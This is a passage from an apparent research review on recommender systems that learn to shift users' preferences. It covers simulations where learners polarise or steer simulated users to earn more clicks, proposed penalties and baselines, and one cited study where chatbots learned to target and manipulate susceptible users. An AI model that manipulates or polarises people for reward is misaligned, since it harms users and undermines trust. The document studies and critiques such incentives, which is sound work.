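Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward at the current step, but always defecting gives −0.5 per step, while always cooperating gives 0. A learner with a discount factor of 0 considers only the current step's reward, so it should defect, and ordinary learners of this kind almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, even though each was still trained only on its current reward. A learner that starts defecting among cooperators scores 0.5 at first, and the outer loop may copy it. But the defectors soon score −0.5 against the cooperators' 0, and the outer loop replaces them.

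This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, so its longer time horizon can't be the only cause. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated one step ago, which makes cooperation look profitable. The same correlation can lead a single learner to cooperate. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. An experimenter who sets $\gamma=0$ to get a myopic control still needs to check that the resulting policy is myopic.

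The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner occupies that copy next. In the game, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

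### A recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues also built a news environment with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, which determines how often it visits, and an interest $W_{x,y}$ in each article type $y$. When the recommender puts article type $\hat y$ at the top of the page, the program makes two updates:

$$g_x\leftarrow g_x+\alpha_1 W_{x,\hat y},\qquad W_{x,\hat y}\leftarrow W_{x,\hat y}+\alpha_2$$

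with $\alpha_1=0.03$ and $\alpha_2=0.003$. It then rescales the user type's interests to a total length of 1, so a growing interest in one topic shrinks the others. The loyalty update represents self-selection, in which people come back to a service that suits them. The interest update represents the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

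The probability that a user of type $x$ visits is proportional to $e^{g_x}$, where $g_x$ is the type's loyalty. Suppose one type has an interest of 0.6 in the articles it sees. Each visit adds 0.018 to its loyalty, so 100 visits multiply its $e^{g_x}$ by about six. If the other types' loyalty stayed the same, its share of the audience would rise from 10 to about 40 percent. In the experiments, a single type usually made up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

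The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict which article the user would click. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 such learners with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps. Both conditions started from the same random seeds. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster and further. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more in total.

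That alone doesn't show that the learners exploited the incentive. A more accurate recommender shows each user the same topic more often, and under this rule repetition is enough to shift interests. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at equal accuracy. Below about 60 percent accuracy, users changed less with the outer loop than without it, and above that level they changed more. This suggests that only the stronger learners exploited the incentive. The comparison is still weaker than a test against a copy of the environment with frozen user interests, because accuracy rises as users become more predictable.

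The published equations can't be exactly what the program ran. If the vector of ten interests has length 1, the softmax formula for clicks gives the favourite topic a probability of at most 24 percent, so no recommender could be 60 percent accurate. The program presumably amplifies the differences between interests, and anyone rebuilding the environment would have to decide by how much.

Context swapping, combined with population-based training, made no significant difference here to how fast or how far users changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable because the copies of the environment diverge. A learner might move from an audience of sports fans to one of political news readers, for whom the best recommendations are different.

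They stress that users shift in this environment "by construction", and that the experiment tests only whether the outer loop increases the shift. The finding matters because outer loops are easy to create by accident. For example, a company that trains myopic click predictors and keeps whichever version has the best monthly figures also selects for effects that are not in any version's training objective.

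### The cost of removing the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues used the same news environment, with 100 random seeds, to test a way of removing the incentive. Their path-specific objective changes the score on which the outer loop selects. Each recommender gets credit for the clicks it would have received if users' interests had developed without its influence. To estimate those interests, they tried three substitutes:

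- the users' original interests
- the interests that users would have developed under random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues (2022) also use as a reference point
- interests that follow a fixed rule, by which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step

All three reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, and random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, users' loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping, the comparison method, slowed both learning and drift at first. It later improved accuracy, and the more accurate recommenders caused more drift.

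Removing the incentive lowers performance only slightly here, partly because a recommender in this environment can predict clicks well without changing anyone's tastes. The loss is larger in Farquhar and colleagues' other example, in which a program must reach an ice cream before it melts and a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and earns a reward of 10, while one trained on a path-specific objective takes the long way round and earns 1. If a platform's revenue depended heavily on changing people's tastes, removing the incentive would cause a similarly large loss.

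The choice of substitute matters more with real people, whose interests also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics on their own. A system that relied on the user's original interests would keep showing them little political content. The other two substitutes allow for some natural change, but someone has to estimate it. A simulator can run the random recommender and record what happens. Farquhar and colleagues explain that with real people, experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step without further assumptions.

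### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans thought that population-based training of small networks was too unlike the reinforcement learning that recommender researchers use, so they tested Q-learning on a simulated user who reads political posts. The recommender chooses 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user is modeled as three click probabilities, $(\theta^L,\theta^C,\theta^R)$, one for each type of source. For a "strong left" user, these start at (0.4, 0.1, 0.1).

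Posts from the opposing side make partisans more partisan. After a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, whether or not they click,

$$\theta^L\leftarrow\min(p\,\theta^L,\;0.75)$$

where the polarisation factor $p$ is random and averages more than 1. The rule for right-wing users is the mirror image. Posts from the user's own side or from the centre change nothing, and users who prefer the centre never change.

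The next table shows the possible gain for a recommender that has full information about the user. It assumes that $p$ is always 1.1, so each opposing post raises by a tenth the probability that the user clicks on a post from their own side.

| User | Starting probabilities | Most clicks with opinions frozen | Most clicks with polarisation | Opposing posts shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 12.0 | 17.95 | 7 |
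| Moderate left | 0.3, 0.25, 0.1 | 9.0 | 16.0 | 10 |
| Centrist | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |

The recommender gains most from the moderate user, who has furthest to move.

In the experiment, the recommender saw only how many posts it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans used tabular Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table, because it provably converges on the best policy. If the recommender hadn't polarised anyone, they could not have attributed that result to poor learning.

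The policy it learned for left-wing users had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing posts and observed the response. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely click. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts to users who were now more likely to click them. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it showed centrists posts that matched their original preferences. The same phases appeared with types of user absent from training, and retraining led to the same strategy.

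Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train a second recommender on users with frozen opinions, the comparison their own definition calls for. But the order of the posts is strong evidence of an incentive to change users' opinions. The recommender shows right-wing posts after it has had time to identify a user as left-wing, even though a strong-left user is four times as likely to click a left-wing post as a right-wing one. There is little reason to show the right-wing posts except for their later effect. The centrists serve as a partial control, since no post can change their opinions and the recommender does not use this strategy on them.

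The comparison with other policies is less informative. One baseline, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then recommended only the source with the highest click rate, earned about as much as the learned policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learned policy polarised users even though a cruder, less harmful policy did similarly well. But the crude policy benefits from polarisation too. A strong-left user sees an average of 3.3 right-wing posts among the first ten, which at $p=1.1$ raises the probability of clicking a left-wing post from 0.40 to about 0.55. A comparison with a recommender trained on users whose preferences could not change would have shown more clearly how much of the reward came from changing them.

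### How much of the result is built in

The main objection to this experiment is that Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users and then found a policy that exploits it. They accept that the model is greatly simplified. They wanted to test whether a standard algorithm would exploit such an effect if it existed, so the experiment provides evidence about how learning algorithms behave, but not about how real people respond to recommendations.

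They based the effect on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. However, Sparr cites a 2021 experiment by Levy in which following news outlets from the other political side on Facebook made people less hostile towards that side. The two findings need not conflict, because hostility and opinions may respond differently, but together they don't justify a simple rule for every user.

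Showing left-wing readers right-wing articles has opposite effects in two of the environments. In the news environment of Krueger and colleagues, it always makes them more interested in right-wing articles, but in Kasirzadeh and Evans's, it makes them more responsive to left-wing ones. A policy learned in either environment would backfire in the other, so neither predicts what a recommender would do to real readers.

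The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. Showing a strong-left user one right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks. Over a session of 30 posts, the recommender recovers that loss only if the post raises the user's later click probability by at least 2.6 percent. Over 3,000 posts, an increase of 0.025 percent would be enough, although such a small effect would be much harder for a learner to detect. None of these environments can supply the measurements needed to determine whether the incentive exists on a real platform.

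*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained chatbots on simulated user feedback and found that manipulation could emerge even if only a very small share of users rewarded it, because the chatbots learned to target those users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender also adapts to each user, so a simulator with realistic average effects could still hide an incentive to exploit a minority.

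The objection is stronger when the recommender doesn't learn. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates 100 users over 30 steps, with 200 repetitions, under a fixed rule that shows people content matching their current opinion. The assumed dynamics push users towards extreme opinions, and more varied recommendations reduce engagement because engagement in the model depends only on agreement. Both results follow from the equations, and as in T-RECS, no recommender learns to exploit them.

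### When polarised users click no more than others

Sparr's environment contains a similar polarising effect but gives a different result. Each user has a belief $u$ between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and each article has a bias $c$ on the same scale. With $d=c-u$, every article shown changes the belief by

$$u\leftarrow u+k\,d\,(1-d^2)$$

where $k$ combines the user's malleability, engagement with the platform and other factors. An article at 0.6 moves a user at 0.2 towards it, by $0.34k$. An article at −1 is so far away that it repels the same user, who moves $0.53k$ to the right. Engagement starts at zero and grows with each click, so a recommender has to earn some clicks before it can influence anyone. Users who don't click become dissatisfied and may leave.

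The probability of a click depends on the distance between the user's position and the article's, not on the user's position itself. An extremist who sees extreme articles clicks as often as a centrist who sees centrist ones. A recommender rewarded for clicks therefore gets almost no extra reward from moving users to the extremes, unlike in Kasirzadeh and Evans's environment.

Sparr trained three recommenders with deep Q-learning and tested them on 1,000 users for up to 500 steps. The first received a point for any click, the second only for clicks on far-left or far-right articles, and the third only for clicks on articles near the centre. The hand-written baseline tried various articles for 25 steps and then recommended only the kind with the highest click rate.

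| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written baseline | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for clicks on extreme articles | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for clicks near the centre | 51% | 23% |

The recommender that was rewarded for any click shifted beliefs little on average. It gathered users around −0.5 and 0.25, close to where the two political camps had started. This left fewer people with extreme views, though the average gap between left and right grew. The algorithms differ from Kasirzadeh and Evans's, so the user model alone may not explain why the results differ too. But the difference in results fits the third of the five conditions, that some preferences must yield more reward than others.

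The recommender that was rewarded for extreme clicks moved most users to one end of the scale or the other. It showed moderately partisan users mildly partisan articles until they were engaged, and only then showed them more extreme ones. Users in the centre were the hardest to move, and nearly half of them left the platform.

Sparr regards the lower click rates and higher user losses as a strong argument against deploying such a system. But the polarising recommender's click rate was only one percentage point lower, and its departure rate only three points higher, than those of the recommender rewarded for any click. A platform that monitored only those two figures might not notice that someone had changed the reward. Depolarising users lowered the click rate by nine points, probably because a recommender can push people towards the extremes by showing them articles they hate but can't draw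 them towards the centre that way.

Deliberate steering has since become a research goal. *ProRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to lead users towards chosen items while keeping them engaged, and reports doing both better than earlier methods on film, game and book data. Its tests simulate the user with BERT4Rec, a neural network that predicts a person's next choice from their previous ones. As with KuaiSim, a change in the network's predictions doesn't show that the same sequence of items would change a real person's interests.

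*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) built an environment to study social media addiction. Its simulated users move between healthy, neutral, platform-use and aftereffect states, and both they and the recommender learn from experience. The experiment counts a user as addicted once they have learned a policy that is not the best one for them, and averages 900 simulations for each combination of settings. Unlike most of these environments, it therefore has a measure other than engagement, though that measure captures a harmful habit rather than a change in taste.

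## How can a simulation tell unwanted preference change from ordinary change?

A simulation can show how a user's tastes change under a recommender, but an experimenter needs a baseline to judge whether the change is unwanted. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use changes that the designer already trusts, such as those the same user would go through if the recommendations were random. In their experiments, the policy with the most engagement did worst by this comparison. The result depends heavily on which changes the designer trusts, though, and the method can't separate changes that users welcome from changes they would resent.

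### Why engagement misses the change

Carroll and colleagues (2022) represent tastes and items as vectors. Engagement with item $x_t$ is how well it matches the user's current tastes $u_t$, calculated as $x_t^\top u_t$. Earlier tastes don't appear in the formula, so a recommender can replace a user's tastes and still score well.

Maximising engagement can favour a change that the user opposes both before and after it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues (2024), a user values being left alone at 5 points and being influenced at 0. Influence puts the user in a state where both values are 20 points higher, so being left alone is worth 25 and being influenced is worth 20. The user would rather be left alone in either state. But a system that keeps influencing the user collects 20 points at almost every step, while one that never influences the user collects only 5 per step.

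### Users who choose convenient tastes

AI safety researchers wrote the rules for taste change in most of the environments in the previous section themselves, but Carroll and colleagues (2022) adapted theirs from an economic theory. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) propose that people choose the worldviews by which they judge their experiences, taking into account how they will judge future ones. For instance, someone about to move to a town where everyone follows football has a reason to become a fan.

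The simulated user does something similar with a feed. At each step, the user considers possible new tastes $u'$ and gives each a value

$$V(u')=\mathbb E_x\big[\lambda\,x^\top u+(1-\lambda)\,x^\top u'\big]$$

where $u$ stands for the present tastes and $x$ for the item the user expects to pick next. The higher the value, the more likely the user is to adopt those tastes. Carroll and colleagues (2022) call $\lambda$ the user's flexibility and set it to 0.9. The name is misleading, because $\lambda$ is the weight on the present tastes, as it is in the online appendix to *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2020). At 0.9, users mostly judge the future by what they like now.

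Suppose a cooking fan expects a feed with nothing but chess. Staying a cooking fan is worth 0 because no item will match, while becoming a chess fan is worth 0.1, so the user has a slight reason to change. With an even mix of cooking and chess, staying is worth 0.73 and changing only 0.32, because a chess fan would pick videos that the present cooking fan doesn't care for. A recommender can therefore change users' preferences by showing them one-sided feeds. Users also expect the next feed to be more one-sided than the present one. They expect each kind of item in proportion to the cube of its present share, so a feed with 60 percent chess leads them to expect 77 percent.

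This calculation assumes that the item a user expects to pick depends on the new tastes, as the corresponding action does in Bernheim and colleagues' theory. But the formula printed in Carroll and colleagues (2022) draws $x$ directly from the expected feed. Taken literally, that would make the next tastes independent of the present ones. Anyone rebuilding the simulation should therefore check which version the program uses.

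This simulation represents a user's tastes as a direction on a circle, from 0 to 360 degrees, and users start near 130 degrees. They choose items by a logit rule in which a factor $\beta$ sets how consistently they pick what they like. $\beta$ has two peaks, 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. When offered an even mix of items that match their tastes and items unrelated to them, users at 80 degrees pick a matching item 73 percent of the time, and users at 270 degrees do so 98 percent of the time. A recommender therefore gains by moving users toward 270 degrees. With random recommendations, most users drift to the nearer peak at 80 degrees instead.

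Carroll and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that they set up the environment so that a reinforcement learning system would act on this incentive. Basing the users on the underlying theory doesn't make them realistic, since Carroll and colleagues (2024) knew of no test of that theory on people.

### Inferring tastes from choices

Users' tastes can't be observed directly on a real platform. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes two ways to model how tastes change: using an existing model, for example from research on how opinions spread, or learning the changes from data. Carroll and colleagues (2022) specified a model to create their artificial users, but their method for predicting taste change has no access to that model and learns only from the slates users were shown and the choices they made.

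The method treats tastes as part of a hidden state that changes from step to step, depending on what the recommender shows. It learns to estimate them as follows:

1. A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and gives a probability to each possible taste at the next step.
2. An assumed choice model combines these probabilities with the next slate to predict what the user will pick.
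3. Training adjusts the network until the choices that users really made become as probable as possible.

In symbols, with $h_t$ for the history of slates and choices up to step $t$,

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1},h_t)=\sum_{u}P(x_{t+1}\mid u,s_{t+1})\,P(u\mid h_t)$$

The first factor in the sum is the assumed choice model, and the second is what the network learns.

To predict the effects of an undeployed policy, the program lets that policy pick a slate, draws the user's choice from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many such roll-outs gives a forecast of how tastes would develop.

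Earlier recommenders have already influenced the users in the logs, so a forecast that starts today would miss that influence. Carroll and colleagues (2022) therefore train two more networks. One estimates a user's initial tastes from later behaviour, and the other predicts how those tastes would have developed if a different policy had been used from the start.

The method needs a choice model because the same behaviour can come from different tastes. Suppose a user picks chess over cooking 70 percent of the time. Under the logit rule, the user could have $\beta=1$ and a match with chess that is 0.85 higher than with cooking, or $\beta=4$ and a difference of 0.21. Without an assumption about $\beta$, which sets how consistently people choose the better match, the program can't distinguish a strong taste from a weak one.

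The training data also made the feed's effect on tastes unusually easy to learn. Carroll and colleagues (2022) simulated 10,000 sessions of ten steps, training on 7,500 and keeping the rest to check the predictions. The feeds in every session varied at random, regardless of what the user liked. Because the feed is what changes tastes in this simulation, this random variation reveals its effect. Logs from a personalised recommender would bring back the problem described for KuaiSim, that a user's history can be evidence of their tastes as well as a cause of them.

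### The distance from a safe shift

Carroll and colleagues (2022) don't try to define a bad change. They list some "safe shifts", meaning ways for tastes to develop that the designer trusts not to be especially harmful, and flag policies that depart from them for closer inspection. The distance between the tastes $u^\pi$ that develop under a policy $\pi$ and the safe ones is

$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t \mathbb E\big[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi}-x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

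where $x_t$ is the item the user picks under the policy. The distance is large when users pick things that suit the tastes they now have but would not have suited the safe ones.

One candidate for the safe tastes is the user's initial tastes, which Carroll and colleagues (2022) call a very crude proposal. The other is the tastes that result from "natural" shift, which would ideally be how tastes develop in someone who knows the whole catalogue and chooses freely from it. No such person exists, so Carroll and colleagues approximate these tastes with the ones a user would develop under random recommendations.

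In a two-step example, a user starts with a liking of 1 for cooking and 0 for chess. A recommender pushes chess, and the user picks a pure chess video at both steps. The user's liking for chess rises to 0.6 and then to 0.8. With random recommendations, it would have risen to 0.28 and then to 0.6.

| Step | Value of the chess video by current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
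| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The final tastes are 1.40 − 0 = 1.40 from the initial tastes and 1.40 − 0.88 = 0.52 from where the natural shift would have taken them, so 0.88 of the 1.40 change would have happened anyway.

This distance depends on the items the user picks as well as on how far their tastes have moved, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose a recommender turned a cooking fan entirely into a chess fan, and the user then picked a video about both in equal parts. The video would match the old and new tastes equally well, so the distance would be zero despite a complete change of taste. An experimenter who has access to the tastes themselves should also compare them directly.

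The two distances can also serve as penalties during training. Subtracting a third of each from engagement leaves a third of the sum of the column totals in the table, so the recommender in effect maximises that sum, which is 2.28 in the example.

### What the penalty achieved

Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained myopic and long-horizon recommenders, with and without the penalty, and tested each on 1,000 simulated sessions. In these tests, the program had access to the true rules for how tastes change.

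| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty had 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, but its sum was 35 percent lower. Judged by users' initial tastes, the items they picked with this recommender had an average value of zero. The myopic recommender's sum was 40 percent lower than that of the long-horizon recommender with the penalty.

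The 35 percent figure is more informative because neither of the recommenders it compares was trained on the sum. The penalised recommender was, so its high score mainly shows that the training worked. Carroll and colleagues (2022) describe its loss of engagement as slight. Engagement was 30 percent lower than with the unpenalised planner, but only 8 percent lower than with the myopic recommender, which is closer to what most platforms have used.

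The penalised planner's distance from the initial tastes was 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, so its users' choices suited their initial tastes better than their tastes at the time. In a simulation where tastes drift anyway, this kind of penalty can make a recommender serve slightly outdated interests.

### How close the learned model came

Carroll and colleagues (2022) then repeated the tests, using the model learned from slates and choices to train recommenders, to estimate the recommenders' scores, or both. The table gives the sums for the long-horizon recommenders.

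| Penalty | Trained on | True sum | Sum estimated by the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | True users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| No | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Yes | True users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Yes | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

A recommender trained on the learned model with the penalty did almost as well with the true users as one trained on them directly. Both penalised recommenders also scored well above both unpenalised ones when evaluated with the learned model.

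The learned model's estimates were worst for the recommenders that changed users most. It overestimated the sums for the two unpenalised recommenders by 2.58 and 3.81 points, but was off by at most 1.18 for the others. For the unpenalised planner trained on true users, it estimated the value by natural tastes at 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. One likely reason is that a planner that steers users towards unusual preferences creates histories unlike those in the training data. A company that relied on such a model would underestimate the harm from the policies it most needed to catch. The published estimates leave out the myopic recommender, so they don't show whether the learned model would have found the 35 percent gap.

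The model predicted natural shifts well, and its forecast for 1,000 users of a random recommender closely resembled what happened to them. This test was easier than it sounds because about 40 percent of the slates in the training data were the same evenly mixed slate that the random recommender always shows.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) also gave the network a choice model with incorrect values of $\beta$ for different tastes. Its predictions of users' tastes stayed close to those of exact inference, which uses the true rules, but became worse as the errors in $\beta$ grew. An incorrect choice model also predicted users' choices less well. Because developers can observe choices, they could use poor predictions as a warning and compare several choice models. But the test changed only how consistently users choose and kept the logit form. Comparing predictions also wouldn't help when two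 choice models explain the same clicks equally well, as in the 70 percent example.

### Problems with both baselines

Judging a recommender by users' initial tastes counts even welcome changes against it, as noted earlier. Serving those tastes can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on what a client initially approves of. If the client starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if the client would have come to question them.

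A user's initial preferences may already be the result of manipulation. If a system optimizes for the initial preferences of a convinced conspiracy theorist, it has an incentive to keep that person convinced. Asking the person again later doesn't necessarily help, because they will express the same preferences.

Judging a system by the user's initial preferences doesn't even rule out influence. Carroll and colleagues (2024) adapt a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into a life he then wants to leave, and keeps him there.

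Defining natural shifts as those that occur under a random recommender allows for some change, but random recommendations can also influence preferences. If half of a catalogue consisted of gambling streams, about half of a random feed would too, and a taste for gambling acquired from that feed would count as natural. The simulation avoids this problem because its catalogue contains every kind of item in equal proportion. Ashton and Franklin think penalising unwanted shifts is a promising idea, but they consider random slates a poor way to define acceptable ones.

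Researchers who measure how much platforms amplify content also struggle to choose a neutral baseline. Carroll and colleagues (2024) list four that have been used: a feed in reverse chronological order, another recommender, random recommendations and no platform. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose politics fills 30 percent of a person's recommended feed but would fill 70 percent of a chronological one, because they follow mostly political accounts. The recommender appears to reduce their interest in politics compared with the chronological feed, but it may well increase that interest compared with having no account.

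Even a better baseline would not separate welcome change from unwanted change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) pair their conspiracy example with one about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. The nudge is worth −100 to her while she is tired and 100 once she is energised, the same numbers as for the man and the conspiracy theories. From the second nudge on, the distance from her initial preferences grows by 200 each time, as it does for him. A formula that uses only these numbers therefore cannot distinguish her welcome change from his unwanted one.

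Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives for such cases and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person that could result prefers that policy to the system doing nothing. It would let an assistant help someone who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, because the stuck person, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. But it would rule out both the conspiracy theories and the trainer.

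### Asking people what they want to like

One answer is Ashton and Franklin's proposal that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, or what they want their own preferences to be. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure likes something but wishes they didn't. People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Someone may be glad to acquire a taste by reading about a subject but object to acquiring the same taste because a company steered them towards it.

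A recommender could predict how an item would change the user and ask for consent before showing it. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch. A recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred for them. A user classified as a fan of 1970s musicals could then reply that this was a passing interest.

The method of Carroll and colleagues (2022) could account for wishes of this kind, because a designer can use any path of tastes as the safe one. Suppose the user in the two-step example says they would like to enjoy chess at a level of 0.8. The two chess videos are worth 1.60 by those tastes and 1.40 by current tastes, so the distance is −0.20 and the method flags nothing. For a user who wants to stay a pure cooking fan, the distance from the same recommendations is 1.40. Testing this would require a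 simulator with a variable for what users want their tastes to be, and none of the simulators described so far has one.

Such wishes are hard to obtain from real people. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that they can't be inferred from behaviour, since someone who clicks on celebrity gossip and wishes they didn't leaves the same record as someone who clicks on it happily. A recommender designed to respect these wishes would almost certainly have to ask users about them. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) similarly distinguishes between what people choose among the options they notice and what they would choose with good information, more options and enough self-control. For example, many users complain about outrage online and still engage with it.

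Ashton and Franklin note that when people are asked about their preferences, they may answer inaccurately, and the wording of the question can influence them. A platform would also have to turn the answers into a ranking. According to *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), researchers know little about how users weigh their values against one another, for instance when someone wants a news feed to be both accurate and uplifting. Asking for consent before each item may also miss the change that matters, because a single video usually changes a person very little. That change may come from hundreds of videos, each of which the user would have accepted.

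The result also depends on when the person is asked. Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul, under which a nudge is legitimate if the person judges themselves better off afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may approve of the manipulation, and suggests requiring approval both before and after. Diana's trainer would fail that test if Diana were asked beforehand, while still on the couch, unless she considered her life as a whole and not just how she felt at that moment.

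A recommender might also manipulate users' wishes about what to like. Ashton and Franklin consider these wishes more stable than tastes. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite a similar answer from the economist David George, who argues that most changes affect only first-order tastes, and that wishes can still serve as a standard as long as they don't change together with the tastes. Neither argument covers a system that gains by changing both. If a recommender persuaded a cooking fan to want to like chess and only then began to show them chess content, the distance between their actual and wished-for tastes could stay near zero throughout. To detect this in a simulation, an experimenter would have to record the users' wishes before the first recommendation and check whether they changed more than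 under a random recommender.

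## How is user state represented when the simulated users are language models?

When a language model plays the user, most of the user state is text. A written profile describes the person, a growing record lists what they have seen and done, and the model predicts what that person would do next. Recommendations enter the record, so they can affect later choices, but usually no equation determines how. Some simulators keep the user's tastes fixed in the profile, while in others the model's output determines whether tastes change. Developers have mostly measured how realistic the simulated users are, not how much a recommender changes them.

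### A profile, a record and a prompt

The simulation loop is the same as in RecSim, but a prompt to a language model replaces the equations. The program writes out a user's profile, some past interactions and one or more items, then prompts the model to predict what this person would do. It interprets the answer as a click, a rating or an exit and adds it to the user's record. Agent4Rec, an early example, gives each user a fixed profile based on real data, according to *Multi-Agent Video Recommenders* (2026). The profile covers the user's tastes, how active they are and how closely they follow popular opinion.

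In a simulator with a state vector, the transition model calculates new tastes from old ones. Here it only adds an entry to the record $M$:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}\cup\{(A_t,c_t)\},\qquad P(c_{t+1})=\text{LM}\big(\text{profile},\,R(M_t),\,A_{t+1}\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the slate, $c_t$ the user's response, LM the language model, and $R$ the rule that selects which memories go into the prompt.

A simulated user's profile might say they dislike horror films while their record shows they rated ten of them 9 out of 10. The language model may follow the profile, take the ratings as a sign that the user's taste has changed, or do something in between. In SARDINE, the setting $\omega$ determines how far ten clicks shift a user's preferences. With a language model, nobody sets the size of that shift, and it may differ between two models or two wordings of the prompt.

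### SUBER's film and book raters

*SUBER* (Corecco, Piatti and colleagues, 2024) is an environment for training recommenders by reinforcement learning on users simulated by a language model. The recommender sees a user's description and past ratings, then picks one film or book. The language model rates the pick, and that rating is the reward. A second language model wrote the descriptions from details such as age, hobby, job, and liked and disliked genres. One user is a 37-year-old detective who collects compact discs, likes romance and horror, and finds action films and comedies too chaotic.

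The ratings stay on record, but a long record doesn't fit into a prompt, so in the main tests the program retrieved only the three past items most similar to the new one. Retrieving the most recent items worked worse. Because the program retrieves by similarity, a recommender's past choices mostly influence how the user rates similar items. A month of war films can affect how the user rates the next war film, but if the user has also rated a few musicals, the war films may not appear in the prompt for a new musical.

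Corecco and colleagues tested whether the record affects the model's ratings. They filled it with high or low ratings for films from one series, such as James Bond, and had the model rate another film from the series. The predictions scored about 0.7 for films and between 0.65 and 0.82 for books, where 1 is perfect, so remembered ratings influence later ones. But as with KuaiSim's histories, the model may be treating the remembered ratings as evidence of a taste the user always had.

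Two optional settings make the users less static. One adds random noise to the ratings to represent drifting interests. The simulator records the noisy rating, which can then affect later ratings, but the noise doesn't depend on what the recommender shows. The other setting represents fatigue by multiplying the rating by $q^{\,n/\Delta t}$, where $q$ is at most 1, $n$ is how often the user has already had the item, and $\Delta t$ is the time since the last occasion. With $q=0.9$, a rating of 8 for a film drops to 5.8 one step after a third viewing but recovers to 7.8 after ten steps. This adjustment affects only the reward and isn't recorded. Users can respond only by giving a rating, so the simulation doesn't represent users leaving.

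Corecco and colleagues trained four standard algorithms for 1.6 million steps each on film recommendation:

| Algorithm | Average rating | Personalisation (0 to 1) | Recommendations in liked genres | In disliked genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.79 | 0.00 | 42% | 15% |
| PPO | 6.91 | 0.99 | 44% | 15% |
| TRPO | 7.25 | 0.35 | 45% | 14% |
| A2C | 7.93 | 0.91 | 49% | 11% |

DQN recommended the same films to everyone, yet its average rating was still 86 percent of A2C's, which suggests that much of the reward comes from films that most of these users rate well. The genre columns compare the recommendations with the written profile, so they measure how well a recommender serves the user's original tastes. The recommender with the highest reward also served those tastes best, and there is no sign that it gained reward by recommending films that didn't fit the profile. But Corecco and colleagues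 describe their users as static and leave changing interests to future work.

### RecInter's changing items

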